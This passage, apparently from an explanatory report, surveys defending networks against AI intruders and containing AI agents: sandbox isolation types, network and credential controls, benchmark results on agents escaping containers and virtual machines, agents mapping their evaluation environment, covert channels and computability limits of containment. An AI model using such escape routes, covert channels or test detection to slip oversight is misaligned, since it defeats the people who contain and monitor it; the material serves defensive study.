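AI is well suited to writing proofs because a small, trusted program can check each one. If a model writes a hundred wrong proofs, the checker will reject them all, and only computing time is lost. AI-written patches usually have no such check, so some pass every test and are still wrong.

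In September 2025, a group that included Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2015 agenda, published a test with more than 12,000 formal specifications. AI models had to write a program for each specification and prove that the program met it. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, 44% in a verifiable form of Rust, and 27% in Lean, where proofs need more detail. Current models would probably do better.

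This is good evidence that AI makes small verified programs less work to produce, but much weaker evidence about large systems, since most of the tasks were short and people had already supplied the specifications. The test also didn't measure how much work it takes to keep a proof up to date as engineers change the code. AI may help a lot with that, but it could also lead people to rely on proofs of specifications that nobody has read carefully, and even a perfect proof of seL4's original specification would not have revealed the one-second delay.

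### Limiting an intruder who gets in

Most organisations will run unverified software for a long time, so they also need to limit what an intruder can do after getting in. Least privilege does this by giving each account and program only the access it needs. If a payroll program can read only the payroll database, an intruder who takes over the program can't use it to read customers' pension records.

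Network segmentation does something similar for machines. Administrators divide the network into segments and block unapproved traffic between them. On an undivided network of 1,000 machines, an intruder on one can try to attack the other 999. With 20 segments of 50 machines, the intruder can directly reach the other 49 in the same segment, plus whatever the approved connections expose. Those connections are often the weak point, because companies add them when departments need to share something and may forget to remove them. Mistakes can also open gaps, as the misconfigured router on AISI's Zero Energy range did.

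Strong authentication makes stolen passwords less useful. Many services send a code to the user's phone, but a fake website can ask for the code and immediately pass it on to the real one. A passkey or hardware security key is safer. It holds a secret that never leaves the device, and it signs each login request together with the address of the website. If a convincing AI-written email gets an employee to log in to a fake site, the real site will reject the signature. These keys don't help if the attacker steals the token that keeps somebody logged in, or persuades the help desk to register a new key.

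None of these measures is a complete defense against the newest models, since GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy's research systems despite several of them. But they can slow an intruder down, which gives defenders time to respond if they notice the attack.

### Why most alarms are false

Some intrusion detectors look for known signs of an attack, such as a file that other attackers have used. Anomaly detectors, which Russell and colleagues proposed in 2015 to help contain AI systems, instead learn what activity is normal. A typical one records which machines each account uses and how much data the account sends, then scores new events by how unusual they are. It can catch new kinds of attack. But it can also raise false alarms, because employees often do unusual, harmless things, and it may miss an intruder who uses a stolen password and does nothing that looks unusual.

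The larger difficulty is that attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity. Suppose a company records 10 million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is then

*P*(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 10) / (0.99 × 10 + 0.001 × 9,999,990) ≈ 0.001

The company gets about 10 true alarms a day and about 10,000 false ones. If an analyst spent five minutes on each, checking a day's alarms would take more than 800 hours. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this base-rate problem to intrusion detection in 1999. A better detector doesn't necessarily solve it, because catching every attack would add only a tenth of a true alarm a day. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

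### Correlation, decoys and AI triage

Defenders can get much closer to that rate by combining evidence. The table shows what happens in the example if the company has several equally good detectors and looks only at events that all of them flag, assuming that their errors are independent.

| Detectors that must agree | True alarms per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 |
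| 2 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 0.01 |

Real detectors do worse, because one harmless event can set off several of them. For example, an administrator repairing a server at 3 a.m. is using a powerful account at an odd hour and may be moving a lot of data. Correlation works best when a harmless event is unlikely to explain all the evidence. At Capita, an intrusion produced a malicious download and an administrator's login less than five hours apart, which together were far more suspicious than the login alone.

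Decoys avoid much of the base-rate problem. A defender can leave a fake password or access key where an intruder is likely to look, and set an alarm to go off when anyone tries it. Employees have no reason to use it, so nearly every alarm is worth investigating. Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents hunting for keys. But a decoy can't detect an intruder who never touches it, and a capable AI agent may learn to tell fake credentials from real ones.

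AI models can also triage alarms, sorting them before a person sees them. Suppose a model dismisses 99% of the false alarms in the example and keeps 95% of the real ones. Analysts would get about 110 alarms a day, nine of them real, which a small team could check. But the model would also dismiss a real alarm about every two days. That may be acceptable if an intrusion sets off several alarms, but much less so if it sets off only one.

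There is less evidence on how well models do this work than on how well they attack. In 2025 Microsoft researchers had models search security logs to answer questions about simulated attacks, and the best model earned a little over a third of the available marks. This result is weak evidence about current triage tools, because investigating an attack is harder than sorting alarms and models have improved since. Triage models also have a weakness that older detectors lack, because attackers can try to hijack them by hiding instructions in file names, web requests and other text the models read.

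### When automatic response does harm

Even a correct alarm is useless if nobody acts on it in time. Software can respond within seconds by disconnecting a machine or locking an account, but it can also do this to people who have done nothing wrong. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that a quick response would prevent and *C* the cost of interrupting harmless work, an automatic response makes sense when

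*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

For the single detector in the example, *p* is about 0.001, so *L* has to be about 1,000 times *C* for the response to be worthwhile. Disconnecting something after every alarm would cause about 10,000 needless interruptions a day. If two independent detectors agree, *p* is about one half, and the response is worthwhile whenever the loss it prevents is larger than the cost of the interruption.

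The harm from cutting off a machine varies enormously. Losing an office laptop for an hour is a nuisance, but cutting off a hospital's records system could injure patients. An attacker who knows what triggers the alarms can even set them off on purpose, so that the defender's own software shuts down the service.

Waiting for a person is risky too, because some intruders now gain privileged access within hours. An automatic rule that isolated employees' computers after a high-priority alert would probably have stopped the intruder at Capita on the first morning. It makes sense to automate steps that cause little disruption and are easy to undo, such as isolating a laptop or suspending a login. A person should decide whether to disconnect a hospital system or a factory, so somebody has to be on call at night.

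## How does a sandbox contain an AI system?

Least privilege and segmentation also help contain an AI agent in a sandbox. Unlike the owner of an office network, the builder of a sandbox can decide in advance everything the agent can reach.

Suppose a company wants an agent to repair a Python program. The agent has to read and edit the code, run the tests, and install packages, the ready-made software that the program depends on. Most packages come from PyPI, a public online index. Even this ordinary job involves running code that nobody has checked, producing files that people will use, and connecting to outside servers.

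### Tools, host and network

AISI has to solve a harder version of this problem when it tests a model's ability to attack computers. On 7 August 2025, AISI released a set of sandboxes for Inspect, its open-source software for testing AI models. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops the model from escaping to or damaging the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls which other systems the model can reach.

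A sandbox can restrict an AI system well in one way and not at all in another. For example, an agent in an excellent virtual machine with an open internet connection can attack a stranger's server without escaping the virtual machine.

Tooling isolation takes the least effort of the three. A model that only summarises documents doesn't need a command line, and without one there is no code to contain. The Python agent does need one, so its builder has to isolate it along the other two axes.

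Inspect and the model run outside the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't need to hold the model or its API key. However, the results of the model's commands come from inside the sandbox, which the agent controls, and AISI says that agents may in future use these results to attack Inspect's own code.

The toolkit offers Docker for simple tests, Kubernetes (which manages many software containers at once) for complex ones, and full virtual machines for high-risk ones. Inspect also has a "local" setting that provides no isolation, which AISI's *Sandboxes* recommends using only inside another sandbox. METR runs its tests on a platform called Hawk, which blocks this setting because it would give the agent's commands access to the credentials of the program running the test.

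### Six kinds of separation

A program must go through the kernel to open a file or send data, and each request it makes is called a system call. A flaw in the kernel can let a program take over the whole machine, so host isolation depends mainly on which kernel receives the agent's calls.

| Kind of isolation | What separates agent and host | What they share | Cost in speed and usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
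| Process restrictions | Rules about which files and system calls a program may use | The kernel, the hardware and any permitted files | Almost no delay, but somebody has to write rules that fit the task |
| Software container | Separate views of files, processes and networks | The kernel and the hardware | Little delay, and most Linux programs work |
| User-space kernel | A program that answers system calls in place of the host's kernel | The hardware and, indirectly, the host's kernel | Slower file access, and some programs fail |
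| MicroVM | A separate kernel, a hypervisor and a few simulated devices | The hardware and the hypervisor | A short start-up delay, fixed memory and often no graphics processor |
| Full virtual machine | A separate kernel, a hypervisor and many simulated devices | The hardware and the hypervisor | A slower start and more memory, but almost any software works |
| Disconnected computer | Physical distance | Whatever people carry in and out | No online packages or models, and a lot of manual work |

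Process restrictions suit short jobs. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a process-restriction tool for AI agents, designed to start in under 10 milliseconds and run at nearly full speed. Its designers considered a software container or microVM too elaborate for a Python command that takes 50 milliseconds.

A software container gives the Python agent more freedom, because the agent can install any software it needs without changing the host's files. But all containers on a machine share the same kernel. MITRE notes that a kernel usually exposes more to attackers than a hypervisor does, and that people therefore generally consider containers a weaker form of isolation than virtual machines. Microsoft does not consider the kernel a sufficient boundary between hostile customers on the same machine.

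gVisor, the best-known user-space kernel, is an ordinary program that imitates a Linux kernel. An attack written for the host's kernel reaches the imitation instead. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents at a healthcare company, reports that gVisor added 2–5 milliseconds to each new connection and 20–40% to the time for reading files in sequence. Nobody would notice the first delay, since the model took 500–3,000 milliseconds to answer. The second matters more for an agent that compiles a large program, and *Sandlock* warns that gVisor can also cause compatibility problems with build tools.

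An agent that takes over the kernel in a microVM controls only that virtual machine's kernel, and still has to break out through the hypervisor or the software that simulates the machine's devices. Firecracker, a widely used microVM system, simulates very few devices. *Tracekit Box* (2026) reports that Firecracker starts in a few hundred milliseconds at most, which is fast enough to create a new machine for every job. Amazon uses Firecracker to run its cloud customers' code, according to *SideKernel* (2026), and Docker, best known for software containers, now puts each coding agent in a microVM (Docker's *Isolation layers*).

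*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) points out that developers may create unintended connections to a disconnected computer to get around technical problems. They would be tempted to do this with the Python agent, because somebody would have to carry every package in and the repaired program out, and the company would need a model that runs on the disconnected machine itself.

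### Differences between products

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, ran the same small data-analysis program in five sandbox products on one server and counted how many different system calls reached the host's kernel. The count was 62 for the product based on software containers, 41 for gVisor, and 25, 13 and 8 for the three microVM products. Fewer kinds of call generally mean that less of the kernel is open to attack.

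Another of their measures put the sandboxes in a different order. They listed 14 kernel features and similar mechanisms that past attacks had relied on, and checked how many a program in each sandbox could reach. The counts were 5 for gVisor, 7 for the Firecracker product, 11 for the software container, and 11 and 12 for the other two microVMs. These counts don't mean that those two microVMs are as weak as the software container, because a program in a microVM may be reaching only the microVM's own kernel. But the differences among the microVMs do show that products with the same kind of isolation can vary a lot in how much they expose.

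The age of the software varied even more. The makers of the underlying isolation software usually had a fix ready when they disclosed a flaw, but the products took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt new versions. The Firecracker product had not changed its default version for customers who run it themselves in 399 days. A customer could therefore choose one of the stronger designs and still get software with flaws that had been public for a year.

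Andronchik and Lokhmakov declined to rank the products overall. One microVM system had no published vulnerabilities, but they found no continuous fuzzing or academic study of it, so this may only mean that few people had looked for any. They also left out attacks between customers who share a machine.

### Letting packages in

METR's platform starts by blocking network access to everything outside the test's own small group of machines, according to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*. Whoever runs the test then names the hosts that the agent may reach. For Python packages, these are PyPI's index and the server that stores its files.

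In METR's stricter setting, a proxy outside the sandbox carries these requests and checks each one, so even an agent with full control of its own machine can't change the rules. By default, the proxy accepts requests that fetch something and allows at most one byte of attached data, which blocks ordinary uploads. For example, the agent can copy code from a site such as GitHub but can't send its own changes there.

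Even a request to fetch a file carries some information out of the sandbox, because the agent chooses the address. METR warns that its limits on the type of request don't restrict what an address or header contains. An allowlist therefore limits who can receive data from the sandbox more than how much data leaves.

A package mirror, which is the company's own copy of the package index, can remove the sandbox's need for an internet connection. It works best if it holds a fixed set of packages and can't reach the internet itself. For convenience, many mirrors fetch missing packages when asked, so a request from the sandbox can cause a request to an outside server. A mirror also has flaws of its own, and if other teams use it, an agent that took it over could change the packages those teams install.

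The company could instead install every likely package before the agent starts and give the sandbox no network at all. This closes the path, but the agent will get stuck if it needs a package that nobody expected.

Some tools bypass the sandbox's network rules. Several AI companies let a model search the web from the company's own servers, so the search never passes through the sandbox. METR treats turning on such a tool as granting network access. Docker warns that some of the tool servers an agent can use run on the user's computer, outside the microVM, and that users should treat them as trusted parts of that computer.

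### Credentials

The Python agent may need a key to download the company's private code. If the builder copies the key into the sandbox, any program there can read it, including a malicious package that the agent installed by mistake.

*Tracekit Box* describes a safer method. The sandbox holds only a placeholder for the key. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key in requests to specified hosts, and removes the key from replies. The agent never sees the real key, so it can't pass the key to anyone.

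But the agent can use the key through the proxy for as long as it runs. If the key allows deleting the code, the agent can delete it. The key should therefore give read-only access to one project and expire soon after the job ends.

### Files, graphics processors and records

The easiest way to get the repaired program out of the sandbox is to share a folder between the sandbox and a developer's computer. According to a University of Cambridge guide, Docker's sandboxes share the project's working files with the agent this way, without exposing the rest of the computer. But when the developer next runs the program, code the agent wrote runs outside the sandbox with the developer's permissions. It is safer to export the changes as text, review them, and run them first in another sandbox.

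Shared storage can also weaken the isolation. On METR's platform, some sandboxes normally run in microVMs that don't support shared storage. If a test needs shared storage, the platform uses gVisor instead, according to METR's *Isolation Levels*.

Graphics processors, which AI research often needs, cause a bigger problem because none of METR's stronger kinds of isolation supports them. A tester can ask for an exception, but that part of the test then runs in an ordinary software container on the host's kernel. METR advises compensating by blocking internet access, monitoring more closely or requiring human approval. Babcock and colleagues had expected this difficulty because the software that controls these processors is complicated and needs direct access to the hardware.

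A sandbox should store records of the agent's actions where the agent can't edit them. In one of METR's microVM settings, each new program has to wait until the system has recorded its start. In a test on half a processor, this wait slowed a loop that kept starting programs from about 410 starts a second to about 35. With 64 such loops running at once, the difference disappeared. The system also records all data entering or leaving the machine, and shuts the machine down after about 8 gigabytes.

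After each job, the company should delete the sandbox and build the next one from a clean copy. Otherwise, a harmful program or stolen password could remain for the next agent to find. Saved packages and shared folders speed up the next job, but they remain after the deletion, so the company should distrust them as much as anything else the agent could have changed.

Any of these controls can fail because of a wrong setting. METR's stricter mode refuses to start a test if it can't apply one of its controls. This annoys users, who may have to rewrite their tests, but they learn about the problem before the agent has a chance to find it.

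### The requirements of Babcock and colleagues

Most of these precautions come from ordinary computer security. Babcock and colleagues were among the first to work out what other precautions AI might require. They wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a person at most mental tasks.

They imagined an AGI trained to get the highest possible score in *Super Mario Bros.* Players had already found bugs in such games that let them run their own code on the console. The AGI might use one to set its score to the largest number the game can store. If the program that reads the score could record a larger number, the AGI would have a reason to break into the computer running the game as well. It might eventually discover the internet and all the other copies of *Mario* with low scores. The AGI could do all this without disliking people or wanting freedom.

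Babcock and colleagues concluded that tests meant to show whether an AGI is safe might themselves be dangerous. They set six requirements for an "AGI container":

- It blocks unintended ways of sending information in or out.
- It protects logs and debugging information from the AGI.
- It supports tripwires (automatic shutdown checks) that the AGI can't remove or closely inspect.
- It lets researchers repeat a run exactly.
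- It allows them to restore the hardware to a clean state.
- It prevents separate tests from exchanging information.

They said no software available in 2016 met all six. The Python sandbox handles logging well if its records and alarms are outside the agent's machine. It is worse at repeating a run exactly, because a package on the public index may change between runs, and a model hosted by another company may not give the same answer twice. Deleting a virtual machine gives the next agent clean files, but it doesn't repair the host's firmware (the software built into the hardware) if the previous agent somehow changed it. METR blocks network traffic between tests, but the tests can share a physical machine, so agents could still communicate through covert channels such as timing.

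Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, divide containment methods into light, medium and heavy, according to the burden they impose. Light methods, such as virtual machines and firewalls, are about as easy to adopt as a software library. Medium ones noticeably slow the work, and heavy ones severely limit what the AI can do. One heavy method allows the AI only a few yes-or-no answers and shuffles them so that it can't use them to manipulate anyone. Babcock and colleagues expected developers in a competitive race to reject heavy methods, and thought light ones unlikely to hold a superintelligent system.

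By these definitions, the Python sandbox is mostly light, although METR's slower recording mode is arguably medium. The yes-or-no method would be very secure but couldn't produce a repaired program.

The 2017 guidelines identified seven subproblems of containment: the threat model, the balance between security and usability, the technical mechanisms, sensitive information, human factors, tripwires, and what happens when one part fails. Every major sandboxing and virtualisation product that Babcock and colleagues checked had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years, so they recommended defence in depth, with different kinds of isolation and alarms that go off when the AI breaks through the first layer.

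This is still good advice, but two layers often share a component. Two software containers on the same host, for example, share a kernel, so one kernel flaw may defeat both. Running a container inside a virtual machine instead gives two boundaries. The guidelines also mention that developers may ignore or disable a tripwire that produces too many false positives.

### What an agent can learn about its sandbox

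Ordinary security may prepare people least for the subproblem of sensitive information. The guidelines suggested withholding facts about the researchers and the sandbox's software from the AI, which could use them to plan an attack or manipulate someone.

In one test, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one of its sandboxes and told it to find out as much as it could about its environment. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent identified AISI by name and worked out an employee's full name from a username in the network settings. It also found a list of more than a thousand models that AISI had modified, and used it to reconstruct a timeline of the institute's research.

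AISI hid more details after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information. The experiment shows that a team of specialists had left far more clues than they realised. AISI had asked the agent to search, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would search while working on something else.

Removing every clue might not help much either, because an unusually empty environment also suggests a test. A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do.

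### Measuring whether agents can get out

AISI and the University of Oxford built SandboxEscapeBench to measure whether agents can break out of software containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that the researchers deliberately added. Some weaknesses were configuration mistakes, and others were old flaws in the kernel or the software that runs the containers.

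The agent was told that it was in a software container and had to get out, but usually not which weakness to find. The container ran inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped was still in a sandbox. The agent succeeded if it read a secret text stored in the virtual machine, outside the container.

This second boundary was useful even while the researchers were building the tests. Models found four unintended ways out, which the researchers then closed. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (2026) describes this as a sign of how easily gaps get into such systems, even when the designers care about security.

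Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. (The paper later gives 56% for Opus 4.5 without explaining the difference, but the 49% comes from the same results as GPT-5's score.) The researchers rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist would need to solve them. The strongest models usually solved tasks at levels 1 and 2, which would take a specialist less than half an hour. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both succeeded in 40% of runs at level 3, and none of the first models solved anything at levels 4 and 5.

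Many escape attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a lot of them. Success also rose with the number of tokens, so a sandbox that contains an agent for ten minutes might not contain it for a day.

GPT-5.2 scored only 27%, although it was newer than GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that its training may have reduced its skill as an agent. Refusals may also have lowered its score. The model initially refused 4 of the 18 tasks, and in 92% of its failed runs it stopped before using up its tokens. Its score may therefore understate what it could do if someone got it to continue.

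Within about two months of the first publication, the researchers tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five tries. This is a large improvement over the earlier scores, but the newer models had 40 times as many tokens as the earlier models, and succeeding once in five tries is easier than succeeding every time. Mythos Preview failed 14 times, which is a success rate of about 84% if it made all 90 attempts.

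In all 14 failures, the agent had crashed the sandbox while trying to break out. The researchers counted these runs as failures because a crash in real use would attract attention and stop the agent. That is reasonable if somebody is watching, but a crash barely hinders the agent if the system restarts the sandbox and lets the agent try again.

SandboxEscapeBench's scores show what agents can do when a software container has a mistake or a missing patch, and the study of sandbox products suggests that missing patches are common. The scores don't measure the chance that an agent would escape from a well-maintained container, because the benchmark deliberately included only known flaws and excluded attacks on the hypervisor, hardware and people. It also had no monitoring, and the agents didn't have to be stealthy.

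Marchand and colleagues advise developers to assume by default that "plain Docker isolation" is insufficient. They also cite the NCSC, which recommends a hypervisor at minimum, with a software container inside it to remove unnecessary rights.

A hypervisor may not contain the newest models either. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that GPT 5.6-Cyber, working alone for hours, escaped three times from an ordinary virtual machine that one of the company's engineers normally used as a sandbox, even after he updated the software. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes the engineer's conclusion that such a machine has "too much attack surface", and that even a harmless-looking feature such as a display adds to it.

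The test ran on one engineer's computer, and he had asked the model to escape. He also tested a full virtual machine with many simulated devices. A microVM has fewer devices to attack, which is a good reason to prefer one for the Python agent, but he didn't test one, so the result doesn't show whether it would have contained the model.

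## Can containment be guaranteed in principle?

The engineer's virtual machine failed to contain GPT 5.6-Cyber because of fixable flaws in its software, but even a flawless sandbox has limits. Engineers can in principle prove that a program in a sandbox can't change certain files or reach certain machines. Stopping every leak of information is much harder, and no proof about a sandbox covers what people do after reading the AI's answers.

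### The confinement problem

Computer scientists studied leaks from isolated programs long before AI agents existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data, such as a company that runs a supplier's tax program on its salary records. The company can limit what the program reads, but it also has to stop the program from passing the salaries to the supplier. Lampson called this the confinement problem. He pointed out that a wrong answer at least gives the customer evidence of the error, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

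Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as a file that the program leaves in the supplier's directory. A subtler one is the bill for the program's use, which the supplier has to see, so the program can encode data in the amount. Even permission to read a file may be enough to leak data, if the system stops anyone from changing a file while another program has it open. The program opens the file to signal a 1 and closes it to signal a 0, and the supplier's program detects each signal by trying to open the same file for writing. The program can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program on the same computer can detect the change in speed.

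Lampson used "covert channels" for paths like the last one, which nobody intended for communication. People now usually include the file trick as well.

The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program never calls on any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical because it rules out even ordinary requests to the operating system. He proposed instead that the operating system ensure that everything an outsider can observe follows a pattern the customer chose, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. But the designers would first have to find every channel, and he doubted there was a rigorous way to do this in any system of even moderate complexity.

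According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that designers could close the file and billing channels with little loss of performance, but that closing the covert ones seemed to slow the system unreasonably. One idea was to give each program a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity, but it was unclear whether this could work, since users can also tell the time without the computer.

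### How much a slow leak can carry

Lampson mentioned a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage: limiting how fast the covert channels can carry information. The time it takes to leak a secret is its size divided by the channel's capacity.

| What leaks | Size in bits | Time at one bit a second | Time at one bit an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret key | 128 | About 2 minutes | Just over 5 days |
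| A page of 2,000 characters | 16,000 | About 4.4 hours | About 1.8 years |
| As much data as the intruder took from Capita | 7.8 trillion | About 247,000 years | About 890 million years |

A limit of one bit a second therefore protects a large database very well but gives a key almost no protection. Replacing a 128-bit key every day doesn't help at that rate, because the whole key can leak in about two minutes. If the defender also slows the channel to one bit an hour, a key replaced daily loses only 24 of its 128 bits, and an attacker would still have 2<sup>104</sup> possibilities to try.

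Adding noise slows a leak without stopping it. Lampson noted that a suitable code can get the message through however small the program's effect on the system is, unless it is exactly zero. If the receiver misreads each signal with probability *p*, information theory gives the most that one signal can carry on average:

*C* = 1 + *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

When the receiver gets 40% of the signals wrong, *C* is about 0.029 bits. Sending the key then takes at least 4,400 signals, or about 73 minutes at one signal a second.

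### The computability argument

Lampson wanted to confine a program without knowing what it would do. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that nobody can always know whether a program would do harm, and concluded that "total containment is, in principle, impossible".

Their argument relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would always be wrong about that program.

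Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm:

1. Suppose a checker always finishes, and always correctly determines whether a program would harm people.
2. Take any program that may or may not stop. Write a new program that runs the old one in isolation and, if it ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if the old one stops, and otherwise does none.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether the old one stops.
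5. Turing proved that no checker can do this for every program, so a perfect harm checker can't exist either.

Pérez-Acle (2026) gives an example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. A program checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. To certify that the program will never open the safe, a checker would have to prove the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran the program for a million steps and the safe stayed shut, but that doesn't show what would happen later.

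Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs to AI by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Judging the machine would then mean judging every program. The Max Planck Society announced the result under a title that makes a much broader claim, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

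The proof about checkers is sound, but the paper defines containment unusually. A machine is "containable" only if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". By this definition, a sealed box that blocks everything does not contain the machine inside. The theorem therefore shows that nobody can sort all harmful actions from all harmless ones. In 1973, Lampson required only that a confined program not leak information, and he accepted that some programs would stop working under confinement.

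### Refusing what nobody can judge

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, makes a related objection. It traces the core of the argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, and points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs. Engineers study particular programs and can often predict what they will do. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

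Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to close this gap by assuming that the AI could run any program. CSER replied that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This reply is less convincing for today's coding agents, because people use them to write and run new programs. CSER also accepted that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice, and called this a great potential source of risk.

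Another reply works even if the AI can write anything. A checker can refuse every program that it can't judge. Let *P* be all the safe programs, *O* the ones that the checker must allow for the AI to be useful, and *A* the ones that it actually allows. Pérez-Acle shows that the checker needs only

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

In other words, it must allow everything necessary and nothing unsafe. The impossibility result applies when *A* has to equal *P*. Linux already uses a checker without that requirement for eBPF programs, which are small programs that extend its kernel. The checker admits programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones.

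A checker can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule on very small model programs. The rule admits only programs that contain no forbidden operation, and it admitted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A better rule would admit more, but he also proves that any fixed rulebook that never admits an unsafe program must exclude some safe ones.

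Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions are possible, but say that the error rate can at best be made arbitrarily small, not zero. (An earlier draft, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, lacked both this concession and the word "total" in the main claim.) The concession is still too pessimistic, because it doesn't distinguish between approving a dangerous program and rejecting a harmless one. A checker that rejects every program it is unsure about can avoid the first error entirely and make only the second.

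Time limits also get around the theorem. If a program may run for only an hour, a checker can run it in a sandbox for an hour and see what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can be much faster than running the program in this way for every program. The finite memory of real computers helps even less. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible states, so with only 300 bits it has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

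How often the hard cases occur depends on who writes the programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps was enough to expose every unsafe one, except possibly among those whose status he couldn't determine. This suggests that violations that appear only after a long run rarely arise by accident. But the check offers little protection against an AI that is trying to pass it, since the AI can write a program that first violates the safety rule at step 129.

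### Proving things about the sandbox

A designer can also restrict what a program can access instead of judging the program itself. In the Goldbach example, if the program has no access to the safe, it doesn't matter whether the conjecture is true. Similarly, the integrity proof for the seL4 kernel shows that the kernel limits what a program can change, regardless of the program's code. The computability argument does not rule out such proofs.

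However, these guarantees apply only to operations that somebody can specify, such as writing to a file or opening a network connection. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the AI's programming language contains an explicit operation that harms humans. Real computers have no such operation for a sandbox to block, since the same command can send a birthday greeting or a fraudulent invoice. Russell and colleagues similarly wrote in 2015 that nobody can verify a specification itself, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition.

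Secrecy is also harder to check than forbidden actions. If a program ever takes a forbidden action, someone who watches it for long enough will see it. Pérez-Acle shows that this isn't true of violations of a rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. Suppose the program publishes a report for one value of the secret and nothing for the other. An observer can't always tell whether the run that published nothing has finished or is only slow, so watching can't confirm every leak.

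Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest filtering an AI's output through a "judge" program that replaces any output it rejects with a safe default. If the AI also has to stop after a fixed number of steps, every output is guaranteed to satisfy the judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge, and warn that the guarantee may not hold when a model runs in a loop as an agent, because the judge checks only one output at a time. The attackers in the GTG-1002 campaign exploited a similar weakness in Claude's safeguards by splitting their operation into harmless-looking pieces.

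### Isolation and usefulness

People can isolate an AI almost completely if they never look at its output, but then they have no reason to run it. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed a way to confine a superintelligent AI while still benefiting from it, though he claimed only that this method might delay the harm. Alfonseca and colleagues quote his view that such an AI should always stay confined "regardless of circumstances".

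A contained AI can still affect the world through any output that people act on. For example, when a company installs a Python program that its agent repaired, its employees take the agent's code past every containment barrier.

Alfonseca and colleagues also credit Yampolskiy with the idea of limiting an AI to yes-or-no answers. Each answer carries at most one bit, so a thousand answers could encode about 125 characters of text. But the number of bits is a poor measure of danger when people rely on the answers. For example, if doctors ask whether a new drug is safe, a single false "yes" could kill their patients.

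In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied a less restricted design, the Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong warns of traps, dependence on the oracle, and social engineering (manipulating people into weakening their own security), but he still calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs.

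Any given system seems safer as an oracle than as an agent, since taking away its tools can't give it new ways to do harm. The advantage shrinks if people carry out whatever the oracle recommends, because they then take the actions it can't take itself. They might also trust an oracle with questions they would never give to an agent.

The difference is largest when people can check an answer without trusting the AI that gave it. Suppose a laboratory asks an oracle to prove a theorem. A proof checker can report whether the proof is valid and delete it before anyone reads it. The laboratory can learn that the theorem is true while giving the oracle almost no opportunity to manipulate anyone. Advice on a new drug or an economic policy is harder to check, because people would ask a superintelligent AI about these things when they couldn't work out the answer themselves, and testing its advice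 might take years.

### Persuading the gatekeeper

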